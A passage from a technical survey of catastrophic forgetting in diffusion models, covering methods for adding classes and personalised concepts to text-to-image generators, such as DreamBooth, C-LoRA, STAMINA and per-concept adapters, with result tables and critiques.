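Ye and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence for $D$ and let $\gamma$ range from 0 to 40. The ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds about 0.69, so they must have used a differently scaled version. The Gaussians in step 3 all have the same variance, so any standard divergence between them depends only on the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two images. The rule could therefore miss a new class with familiar colours and layout, or add a component because the background changed. On MNIST, where pixel differences are informative, the rule did add components when the digits changed.

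The method averaged an FID of 56.2 on four datasets, each split into pairs of classes, compared with 84.9 for a single diffusion model with a store of past images. Some of that advantage may come from having several networks instead of one.

It still allows some forgetting, because a component is guaranteed to keep what it learned only after it is frozen. Until then, the newest component trains on a sliding window of recent images and can forget what it learned a little earlier. At the end, an optional pruning step finds the two most similar components and deletes the one that is closer to all the rest, so the model loses anything that only the deleted component could generate.

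Sampling picks one component at random, with equal probabilities, and uses it for all the denoising steps. If there were two components, and one had learned eight classes and the other only two, those two classes would make up half of the output. The model has no labels, so the user cannot correct this by asking for particular classes.

### Combining separate models at every step

Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2023), in *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models*, also train separate models or adapters on separate data, but combine their predictions instead of choosing one model. If source $i$ supplies a share $\lambda_i$ of all images and $p_i(x_t)$ is the density of its noisy images, the correct prediction for the whole collection is

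$$\epsilon(x_t,t) = \sum_i w_i\,\epsilon_i(x_t,t), \qquad w_i = \frac{\lambda_i\,p_i(x_t)}{\sum_j \lambda_j\,p_j(x_t)}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability that the noisy image came from source $i$. Palma and colleagues derived the same kind of weighted average for trajectory replay, where a single network has to learn it. Here the models stay separate, and the program computes the average at every sampling step.

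At the start of sampling, the image is pure noise and could have come from any source, so the weights match the sources' shares. As the image takes shape, one model's weight comes to dominate. With a model of birds and a model of cars, the weights separated within about ten steps. Plain averaging, which keeps the weights equal throughout, produced distorted images with parts of both.

Golatkar and colleagues tested this on photographs of pets, birds and cars by dividing each dataset's classes among adapters on one frozen transformer. The table shows FID averaged over the three datasets. Joint training scored 5.93.

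| How the program combines adapters | 2 adapters | 4 adapters | 8 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from a classifier | 5.73 | 6.48 | 6.54 |
| Plain average | 6.73 | 8.29 | 19.20 |
| One adapter at random at each step | 5.69 | 6.73 | 8.36 |

With eight adapters and classifier weights, the average result is about 10% worse than with joint training, and the result on birds is 19% worse. The results probably depend on starting from a good pretrained network, which all the adapters share. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) trained a separate diffusion model for each condition and found slightly worse results overall than with one shared model, but it multiplied the models' distributions instead of mixing them.

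Separate models make deletion easy, because removing one source's model removes everything learned from that source. Deleting images from a replay store leaves what the model has already learned from them. Sampling is slower with separate models, because eight full models need eight predictions at every step. *Divide-and-Denoise* (2026) extends coordination during sampling to models with different architectures, provided they work on compressed images of the same dimension.

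When the label is unknown, the weights have to be estimated, which Golatkar and colleagues do with a small classifier trained on noisy images from every source. Adding a source means retraining that classifier with old images or substitutes for them, because a classifier trained only on the newest source would forget the others. If the user gives a label that only one adapter has learned, that adapter's correct weight is 1 and no classifier is needed. The formula is still useful for guidance, because the no-label prediction should describe all the sources together.

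### How well does "no forgetting" hold up?

The guarantee holds very well over long sequences when labels are known. FunLoRA trains each class separately on the same frozen trunk, so adding a class cannot disturb earlier ones, and the order of the later additions doesn't matter. When Enescu and Sahbi split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks instead of five, JDCL's accuracy fell by 19 points and FunLoRA's by 2.6. FunLoRA's loss is probably due to its starting trunk, which has learned ten classes instead of twenty, because the additions cannot interfere with each other.

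Adding many classes this way makes the original trunk hard to replace, because each class's added weights work only with the trunk they were trained on. Switching to a better trunk means retraining every added class, and the data for that may no longer exist. Merging the separate weights into one network, as people often do with LoRAs for text-to-image models, removes the guarantee that old classes stay unchanged.

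Having few examples of the new classes does not harm the old ones, but it makes images of the new classes worse. In the GAN experiments, cutting the number of images per class from 600 to 100 raised FID from about 30 to 55 for ten new classes, even with the generator frozen. The Dynamic Expansion Diffusion Model had an FID of 140 on a few-example version of ImageNet, which was poor but still the best in its comparison. FunLoRA's experiments used at least 500 images per class, so its performance with ten or twenty is unknown.

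Fully isolating each class's parameters may also prevent useful sharing between classes. *One Adapter, One Pass* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier with one continually trained adapter outperformed classifiers with many adapters on three benchmarks, once the outdated class statistics in its final layer were corrected. Separate adapters helped only when the tasks were clearly distinct. The result may not carry over to generators, which have no such final layer to correct, but it is a reason to test one shared adapter for groups of similar classes.

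The most serious weakness is a trunk that has learned only a few classes. On CIFAR-100, FunLoRA fell short of joint training by 4.4 points when the first task had twenty classes and by 7.1 when it had ten. On CIFAR-10, where the first task had two classes, it fell short by 6.5. Pretraining the trunk without labels on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, reduced these gaps to 1.3, 1.8 and 4.3 points. The jointly trained generator had no such pretraining, and the gaps would probably be larger if it had.

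The number of images may matter as much as the number of classes. The trunk with ten CIFAR-100 classes was trained on 5,000 images, half as many as the one with twenty. The GAN that learned to generate flowers and brain scans had first been trained only on faces, but on a large collection of them. None of these experiments varied the number of classes and the number of images separately.

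## What happens when concepts are added to large text-to-image models?

The models in the previous sections had a fixed list of classes and a label for each. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion takes a written prompt instead. A user who wants to add a concept, such as their own dog, usually has only three to five photographs of it. The old "classes" are everything the model could already generate, from vacuum cleaners to oil paintings, so nobody can list them all or score each one.

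Adding concepts to a large text-to-image model can damage it in three ways. The model can lose a concept the user added earlier, blend similar concepts so that one dog gets another's markings, or get worse at generating images unrelated to any added concept. Researchers often call all of these forgetting, but each needs its own test, and a method that prevents one may not prevent the others.

### How a prompt enters the network

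A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word. The U-Net then reads them through cross-attention layers:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W^Q f,\quad K = W^K c,\quad V = W^V c$$

Here $f$ holds the image features, $c$ holds the text vectors and $d$ is the length of each query vector. For every position in the image, the softmax gives a weight to each word, and the position receives the weighted average of the words' values in $V$. All prompts share the matrices $W^K$ and $W^V$, so adjusting them for a new word also changes what the old words contribute.

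Methods differ in how much of the network they train. Textual Inversion freezes the network and learns only a vector for a new word, much like adding one row to an embedding table. Custom Diffusion also trains the cross-attention key and value matrices, $W^K$ and $W^V$, which make up about 2% of the U-Net. DreamBooth trains the whole U-Net.

### DreamBooth and prior preservation

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) pairs each photograph of a new dog with a prompt such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little meaning of its own. The word "dog" lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs. Training all layers gave the closest likeness, but it also made the model slowly forget how to generate other dogs. Its images of the new dog also became less varied, tending towards the poses in the photographs.

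Their remedy starts before training, when the original model generates about 1,000 images from the prompt "a dog". Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\lVert \hat x_\theta(x_t, c) - x\rVert^2 + \lambda\,w_{t'}\,\lVert \hat x_\theta(x^{\text{pr}}_{t'}, c_{\text{pr}}) - x^{\text{pr}}\rVert^2\right]$$

where $x$ is a photograph with prompt $c$, $x^{\text{pr}}$ is a generated image with the prompt $c_{\text{pr}}$ ("a dog"), and $\hat x_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the clean image. The weights $w$ depend on the noise level. The second term is the prior-preservation loss. It is plain generative replay with a fixed set of images, but it rehearses only one old class, the one that the new concept belongs to.

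With $\lambda = 1$, about 1,000 training steps are enough, which takes five minutes on one graphics card. Images from DreamBooth had a similarity of 0.67 to the real subject, measured with features from the vision network DINO. Textual Inversion, which only learns a new word, scored 0.57, and different real photographs of the same subject scored 0.77. Training the network can therefore capture details that learning a word alone misses.

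Prior preservation also has drawbacks. According to *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024), on some datasets it noticeably worsens images of ordinary members of the class, which it is meant to protect. *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) finds that prior preservation often makes the new subject less recognisable, and that a smaller $\lambda$ restores some of the likeness.

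### Damage to unrelated concepts

Rehearsing "a dog" does not directly protect unrelated concepts such as microwaves or forests. Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues measured the damage to such concepts in *Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization* (2024). They customised Stable Diffusion separately for each of ten concepts, including a lamp, a cat, a lighthouse and two people, using five images per concept. They tested both DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion, each with prior preservation.

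Their first test used 10,000 prompts written by real users. For each prompt, they generated one image before customisation and one after, both from the same random noise. They then compared the two using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Most images changed somewhat, and some no longer matched their prompts at all.

The next test used the diffusion model as a classifier. Given a real image $x$ and candidate classes $c_1,\dots,c_N$, the probability of each class is

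$$p(c_i\mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_i)\rVert^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_j)\rVert^2\right)}$$

The most probable class is the one whose name most helps the model remove the noise. A drop in accuracy therefore means the model has partly lost the connection between words and the appearance of the things they name.

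Laria and colleagues also generated 1,000 images for each of 19 prompts, such as "forest" and "street", and compared them with the original model's images. They measured the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is related to FID but suits smaller samples, and the distance between the two sets' colour distributions. The table gives averages over the ten customised models. The last two columns of its first row compare two sets of images from the original model.

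| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Pets | Food | Aircraft | KID | Colour drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.6% | 86.9% | 71.1% | 23.4% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| DreamBooth | 75.9% | 82.6% | 65.5% | 19.4% | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| DreamBooth + drift correction | 81.0% | 86.6% | 69.1% | 21.4% | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Custom Diffusion | 80.0% | 83.5% | 65.3% | 19.4% | 1.40 | 0.52 |
| Custom Diffusion + drift correction | 82.4% | 86.4% | 69.2% | 21.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |

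Learning a single concept with DreamBooth reduced accuracy by 4 to 6 points on these four datasets. Accuracy on some classes fell by more than 60 points. In one case, the model classified vacuum cleaners as microwaves, drills or laptops. In datasets with about a hundred classes, the worst result will look bad partly by chance, but the worst class also lost 32 points on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

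Custom Diffusion changed the generated images about as much as DreamBooth did, although it trains only a fiftieth as many weights. Related concepts changed more than distant ones. The background colours in the training photographs also affected the colours of unrelated images.

Prior preservation prevents much of this damage, but not all of it. DreamBooth's CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 63.2% without rehearsal images. It was 76.1% with 50 images and 77.1% with 2,000, so beyond a small number, more images of one class do little to preserve the others.

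The empty prompt, which guided sampling uses as its null label, drifted less than most prompts, with a KID of 0.59 under DreamBooth against an average of 1.41. DreamBooth's loss never trains on the empty prompt, so the model's prediction for it changes only through the shared weights. Drift in this prediction may therefore be a smaller problem here than in a class-conditional model that keeps training its null label on new images.

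### Is the drift specific to one model?

Laria and colleagues also applied DreamBooth to Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Sana, which use transformers instead of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net. All four models changed in similar ways on the 10,000 prompts, so the drift is not specific to one architecture.

That cross-model comparison used only CLIP similarity, which measures how much images change, not whether they get worse. An image that changes to show a different make of car still satisfies the prompt "a car". In the same test, storing a model's weights at lower precision produced a similar shift, though users often accept this form of compression as nearly harmless. The classification results are better evidence of damage, but the comparison did not include them.

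### Drift correction

The proposed fix applies generative distillation to the prior-preservation images, with the original model as the teacher. It recovered most of the lost accuracy and cut KID by more than two thirds. In a user study, 24 participants judged the corrected model's image closer to the original model's 66% of the time.

Training the new model to match the original's predictions on pictures of lamps also protected its ability to generate aircraft and food. A likely reason is that the two models start out identical, so the distillation loss has no gradient at first and resists only changes that the new concept causes. The ordinary noise-prediction loss has a random gradient in every batch, which moves the weights even when the model has forgotten nothing.

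Drift correction did not make images look less like the new subject with DreamBooth or Custom Diffusion. With SVDiff, another customisation method, it lowered DINO similarity from 0.50 to 0.43, so the correction can interfere with learning.

### C-LoRA

Each of those models learned only one new concept. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Diffusion*, studied the case where users add concepts one after another and do not keep the old photographs. They found that Custom Diffusion forgets earlier concepts badly, especially similar ones such as human faces.

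Their method, C-LoRA, adds a new low-rank change to $W^K$ and $W^V$ for each concept:

$$W_t = W_{\text{init}} + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} A_k B_k + A_t B_t$$

Only the thin matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ train, while the earlier pairs stay fixed. Training also minimises a penalty, which they call self-regularisation:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \left\lVert\, \left|\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}A_kB_k\right| \odot A_tB_t\, \right\rVert_F^2$$

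The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of this product. If the earlier concepts have changed a weight by 2, changing it by another 1 adds 4 to the penalty. If they have changed it by 0.1, the same change adds 0.01. New concepts therefore tend to change weights that earlier ones changed little or not at all.

C-LoRA is like EWC, except that it measures a weight's importance by how far the weight has moved from its pretrained value. Calculating this requires no old data, but a weight can move far without being very important.

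C-LoRA also changes the prompts by starting each new word from a random vector and leaving out general words such as "person". Smith and colleagues found that concepts interfered more when their prompts shared a general word.

### Why C-LoRA saturates

The same group tested C-LoRA on longer sequences in a follow-up, *Continual Diffusion with STAMINA* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2023). The table gives two scores for each sequence. The first is the average distance between the CLIP features of generated and real images after the model has learned the last concept. The second, forgetting, is the average distance between the images the model generates for a concept just after learning it and those it generates at the end of the sequence. Lower is better for both.

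| Method | 20 faces | 20 waterfalls | 50 faces and waterfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom Diffusion | 7.58 / 6.56 | 5.20 / 5.10 | 5.99 / 5.67 |
| Custom Diffusion + EWC | 7.39 / 5.81 | 5.10 / 3.56 | 5.15 / 3.95 |
| Improved Textual Inversion | 2.37 / 0.00 | 2.91 / 0.00 | 2.52 / 0.00 |
| C-LoRA | 2.25 / 0.33 | 3.09 / 0.38 | 3.09 / 1.41 |
| STAMINA | 2.18 / 0.03 | 2.42 / 0.01 | 2.29 / 0.01 |

C-LoRA forgets far less than Custom Diffusion, even when Custom Diffusion is combined with EWC. But on waterfalls and on the longest sequence, C-LoRA does worse than Textual Inversion, which doesn't change the network.

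C-LoRA's weights changed a lot while it learned the first few concepts, and then hardly at all. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which becomes more restrictive as the weights move further from their pretrained values. A low-rank matrix makes the problem worse because it usually changes almost every entry at least a little, so few weights are completely free of the penalty after one concept.

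Jha, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Your Own Secrets*, found that the penalty pushes new changes towards zero from the second concept onwards, which explains why C-LoRA learns later concepts badly. They also blame this effect for the loss of the first concept. That is harder to explain, because in the formula above a new change of zero would leave every earlier concept exactly as it was.

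### STAMINA's masks

STAMINA makes the low-rank changes sparse. It multiplies each one by a mask $M_t$ of zeros and ones:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + (A_tB_t)\odot M_t$$

An extra loss term penalizes the number of ones in the mask, so the mask keeps only the entries that the new concept needs. Gradient descent cannot directly train a choice between zero and one, so STAMINA uses a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax. One small network produces the mask, and another produces the new word's vector. STAMINA keeps C-LoRA's penalty in the loss. After training, it adds the masked change to the main weights, so sampling is no slower.

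Across 50 concepts, STAMINA scored 2.29, close to the upper bound of 2.16 that Smith and colleagues obtained with Custom Diffusion. It needed 500 training steps per concept, compared with C-LoRA's 2,000.

In STAMINA's ablation, replacing the network that produces the word vector with an ordinary learned vector worsened the score from 2.29 to 3.89, though longer training narrowed the gap somewhat. Removing the masks worsened the score only to 2.91. Part of STAMINA's advantage may therefore come from learning better word vectors, which leaves less for the shared weights to learn.

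### Using the model as a classifier

Jha and colleagues replace C-LoRA's penalty with EWC on the low-rank weights. They also use the diffusion model's own class probabilities, computed as in the test for unrelated concepts, to decide which weights are important. The loss behind their Fisher estimate is

$$L_{\text{ewc}} = L_{\text{denoise}} + \delta\left[H(p, c_n) - \sum_{i<n} H(p, c_i)\right]$$

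where $c_n$ is the current concept, the sum covers the earlier ones, $H$ is the cross-entropy and $p$ holds the class probabilities. Weights that help tell the concepts apart then count as important. To save time, each step compares only five concepts.

They can also add distillation, in which the student matches the noise predictions and class probabilities of two teachers, the newest adapter and a randomly chosen earlier one. Only images of the new concept are available for this.

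The table shows results for six objects and ten waterfalls, averaged over three seeds. "Distance" again means distance to the real images, and lower is better. Backward transfer measures how that distance changes for earlier concepts, and more negative values mean more forgetting.

| Method | Objects: distance | Objects: backward transfer | Waterfalls: distance | Waterfalls: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
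| Textual Inversion | 185.7 | 0 | 95.1 | 0 |
| LoRA, no protection | 176.4 | −118.6 | 92.6 | −112.8 |
| C-LoRA | 117.2 | −107.5 | 68.8 | −16.5 |
| EWC | 105.1 | −99.3 | 44.5 | −43.1 |
| EWC + class probabilities | 102.8 | −102.5 | 38.4 | −5.6 |
| EWC + distillation + class probabilities | 94.1 | −92.4 | 36.1 | −3.9 |

EWC alone accounts for most of the improvement over C-LoRA. Adding class probabilities to EWC clearly helped with waterfalls, which are hard to tell apart. For the objects, it slightly improved the distance but made backward transfer slightly worse, although the paper's text counts that change as an improvement. Distillation alone scored 198.5 on the objects, which is worse than using no protection against forgetting, so it needs EWC to be useful.

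Jha and colleagues also tried 50 concepts. C-LoRA saturated again, while EWC with class probabilities performed better, particularly after the 35th concept. With six concepts, their EWC version took 5.3 seconds per training iteration and C-LoRA took 0.8. With 50 concepts, the EWC version took 5.5 seconds and C-LoRA took 3.8, because C-LoRA's computation grows with the number of concepts.

This comparison did not include STAMINA, so it is unknown which of the two methods is better. The distances reported in the two papers cannot show which is better, because C-LoRA scores about 3 on waterfalls in one and about 69 in the other.

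### Latent replay

Rehearsal is simpler if the user can keep old photographs. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* stores them in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion works on. The experiment added a dog, a toy, a cat, a backpack and a plush toy in turn, training the whole U-Net and repeating the sequence ten times. The CLIP similarity between generated images and the real photographs fell by an average of 16.2 points with no protection, 13.6 with ten stored images and 4.8 with 480 compressed ones. The ten images and the 480 compressed ones each take up about 30 megabytes in total.

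That comparison makes compression look better than it is. Each concept had only 8 to 15 photographs, so 480 places could hold all the old data several times over. The calculation also assumes 3 megabytes per ordinary image, because it stores every pixel value as a 32-bit number. In a normal photo format, 30 megabytes could easily hold every photograph in the experiment. The result mainly shows that keeping all the old pictures works much better than keeping ten.

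### Blending similar concepts

In *Adversarial Perturbation Shield*, Lan, Maeda and colleagues (2026) focus on blending, which they call concept bleed-through. For example, after a model learns a table and then a chair, a prompt for one may produce an image with features of the other.

Their method alters the new training photographs instead of the model. For each photograph $x$, it searches for a change $\delta$ that is almost invisible, at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel value, and solves

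$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 8/255} \lVert E(x^{\text{target}}) - E(x+\delta)\rVert^2$$

Here $E$ is the encoder that compresses images for the diffusion model, and $x^{\text{target}}$ shows something unlike the earlier concepts. The chair's compressed images then lie further from the table's. Artists use a similar tool, Nightshade, to sabotage models that train on their work. The shift therefore has to stay small, or the model will learn to generate the target instead of the chair.

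Averaged over 100 sequences of two concepts, the distance to the real images fell with the altered photographs from 2.95 to 1.99 for C-LoRA, from 2.34 to 1.92 for STAMINA and from 2.11 to 1.98 for a method called CIDM. Forgetting rose from 0.23 to 0.32 for C-LoRA and hardly changed for STAMINA and CIDM.

Lan and colleagues conclude that targets unlike the new concept work best. For the chair, the distance was 1.92 with a dog as the target and 2.82 with a vase. But it was 1.94 with a microwave, nearly the same as with the dog, even though they class the microwave as one of the more similar targets, so the rule is uncertain.

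Blending is the least well tested of the three problems. The main scores do not distinguish a blended chair from a badly drawn one, and the paper shows only example images for a sequence of ten concepts. In the tests on faces and waterfalls, a worse score could also mean either a lost concept or a mixture of two. A more direct test would measure how often a recognition system mistakes each generated concept for one of the others.

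Several groups have tested the loss of added concepts much more thoroughly, over as many as 50 additions, though mostly on early versions of Stable Diffusion. There is good evidence about general ability after one addition but not after many, because tests of sequential methods score only the added concepts.

### One adapter per concept

Most of these problems disappear if the user trains a separate adapter for each concept on the original model and loads it only when the prompt contains that concept's word. This gives the same guarantee as class-specific weights on a frozen trunk. An adapter the size of C-LoRA's has about 0.8 million weights, or 3 megabytes at standard precision. Fifty adapters would take about 155 megabytes, compared with 3.4 gigabytes for the U-Net.

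A loaded adapter can still distort the rest of the picture. Laria and colleagues' results suggest that an adapter trained on a dog might alter the colours of the forest behind the dog, so drift correction remains useful during training.

The main argument for training one model in sequence is that users want several concepts in one picture. Smith and colleagues give the example of a grandparent sitting with a new pet. Training separate adapters and averaging them instead works badly. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, averaging gave a distance of 312.4 on the six objects, far worse than training one adapter in sequence with no protection against forgetting.

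Better ways of combining them exist. Dong (2024), in *How to Continually Adapt Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Flexible Customization?*, introduced CIDM, which keeps every concept's low-rank change $\Delta W_i$ and mixes them at sampling:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \psi_i\,\Delta W_i$$

The weight $\psi_i$ is larger when the words in the prompt are more similar to concept $i$. During training, CIDM also penalises overlap between the adapters of different concepts.

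Kaushik, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Less by Learning Together through Concept Consolidation*, argue that some overlap is useful because one concept can help the model learn another. They first train each concept separately. In a second round, a small transformer learns how strongly to apply the overlap penalty to each pair of concepts. The order of the concepts doesn't matter, but the second round needs all of them.

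On three sets of ten concepts, this raised CLIP similarity to the real images from CIDM's 78.0 to 79.8, from 73.3 to 76.1 and from 81.2 to 83.7. More than half of the first gain came from a single concept. Naive fine-tuning scored 73.7 on that first set, so the methods differ little on these averages. Training took about twice as long as with CIDM, and sampling took about the same time.

Separate adapters make sequential training unnecessary when each picture contains only one added concept, and the case for sequential training is still weak when a picture combines several. Smith and colleagues show some pictures that combine a learned person with a learned waterfall, but they also report failures and give no scores for such combinations. A useful experiment would be to give the same multi-concept prompts to STAMINA, CIDM and a set of separately trained adapters, and count how many of the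 requested concepts appear correctly.
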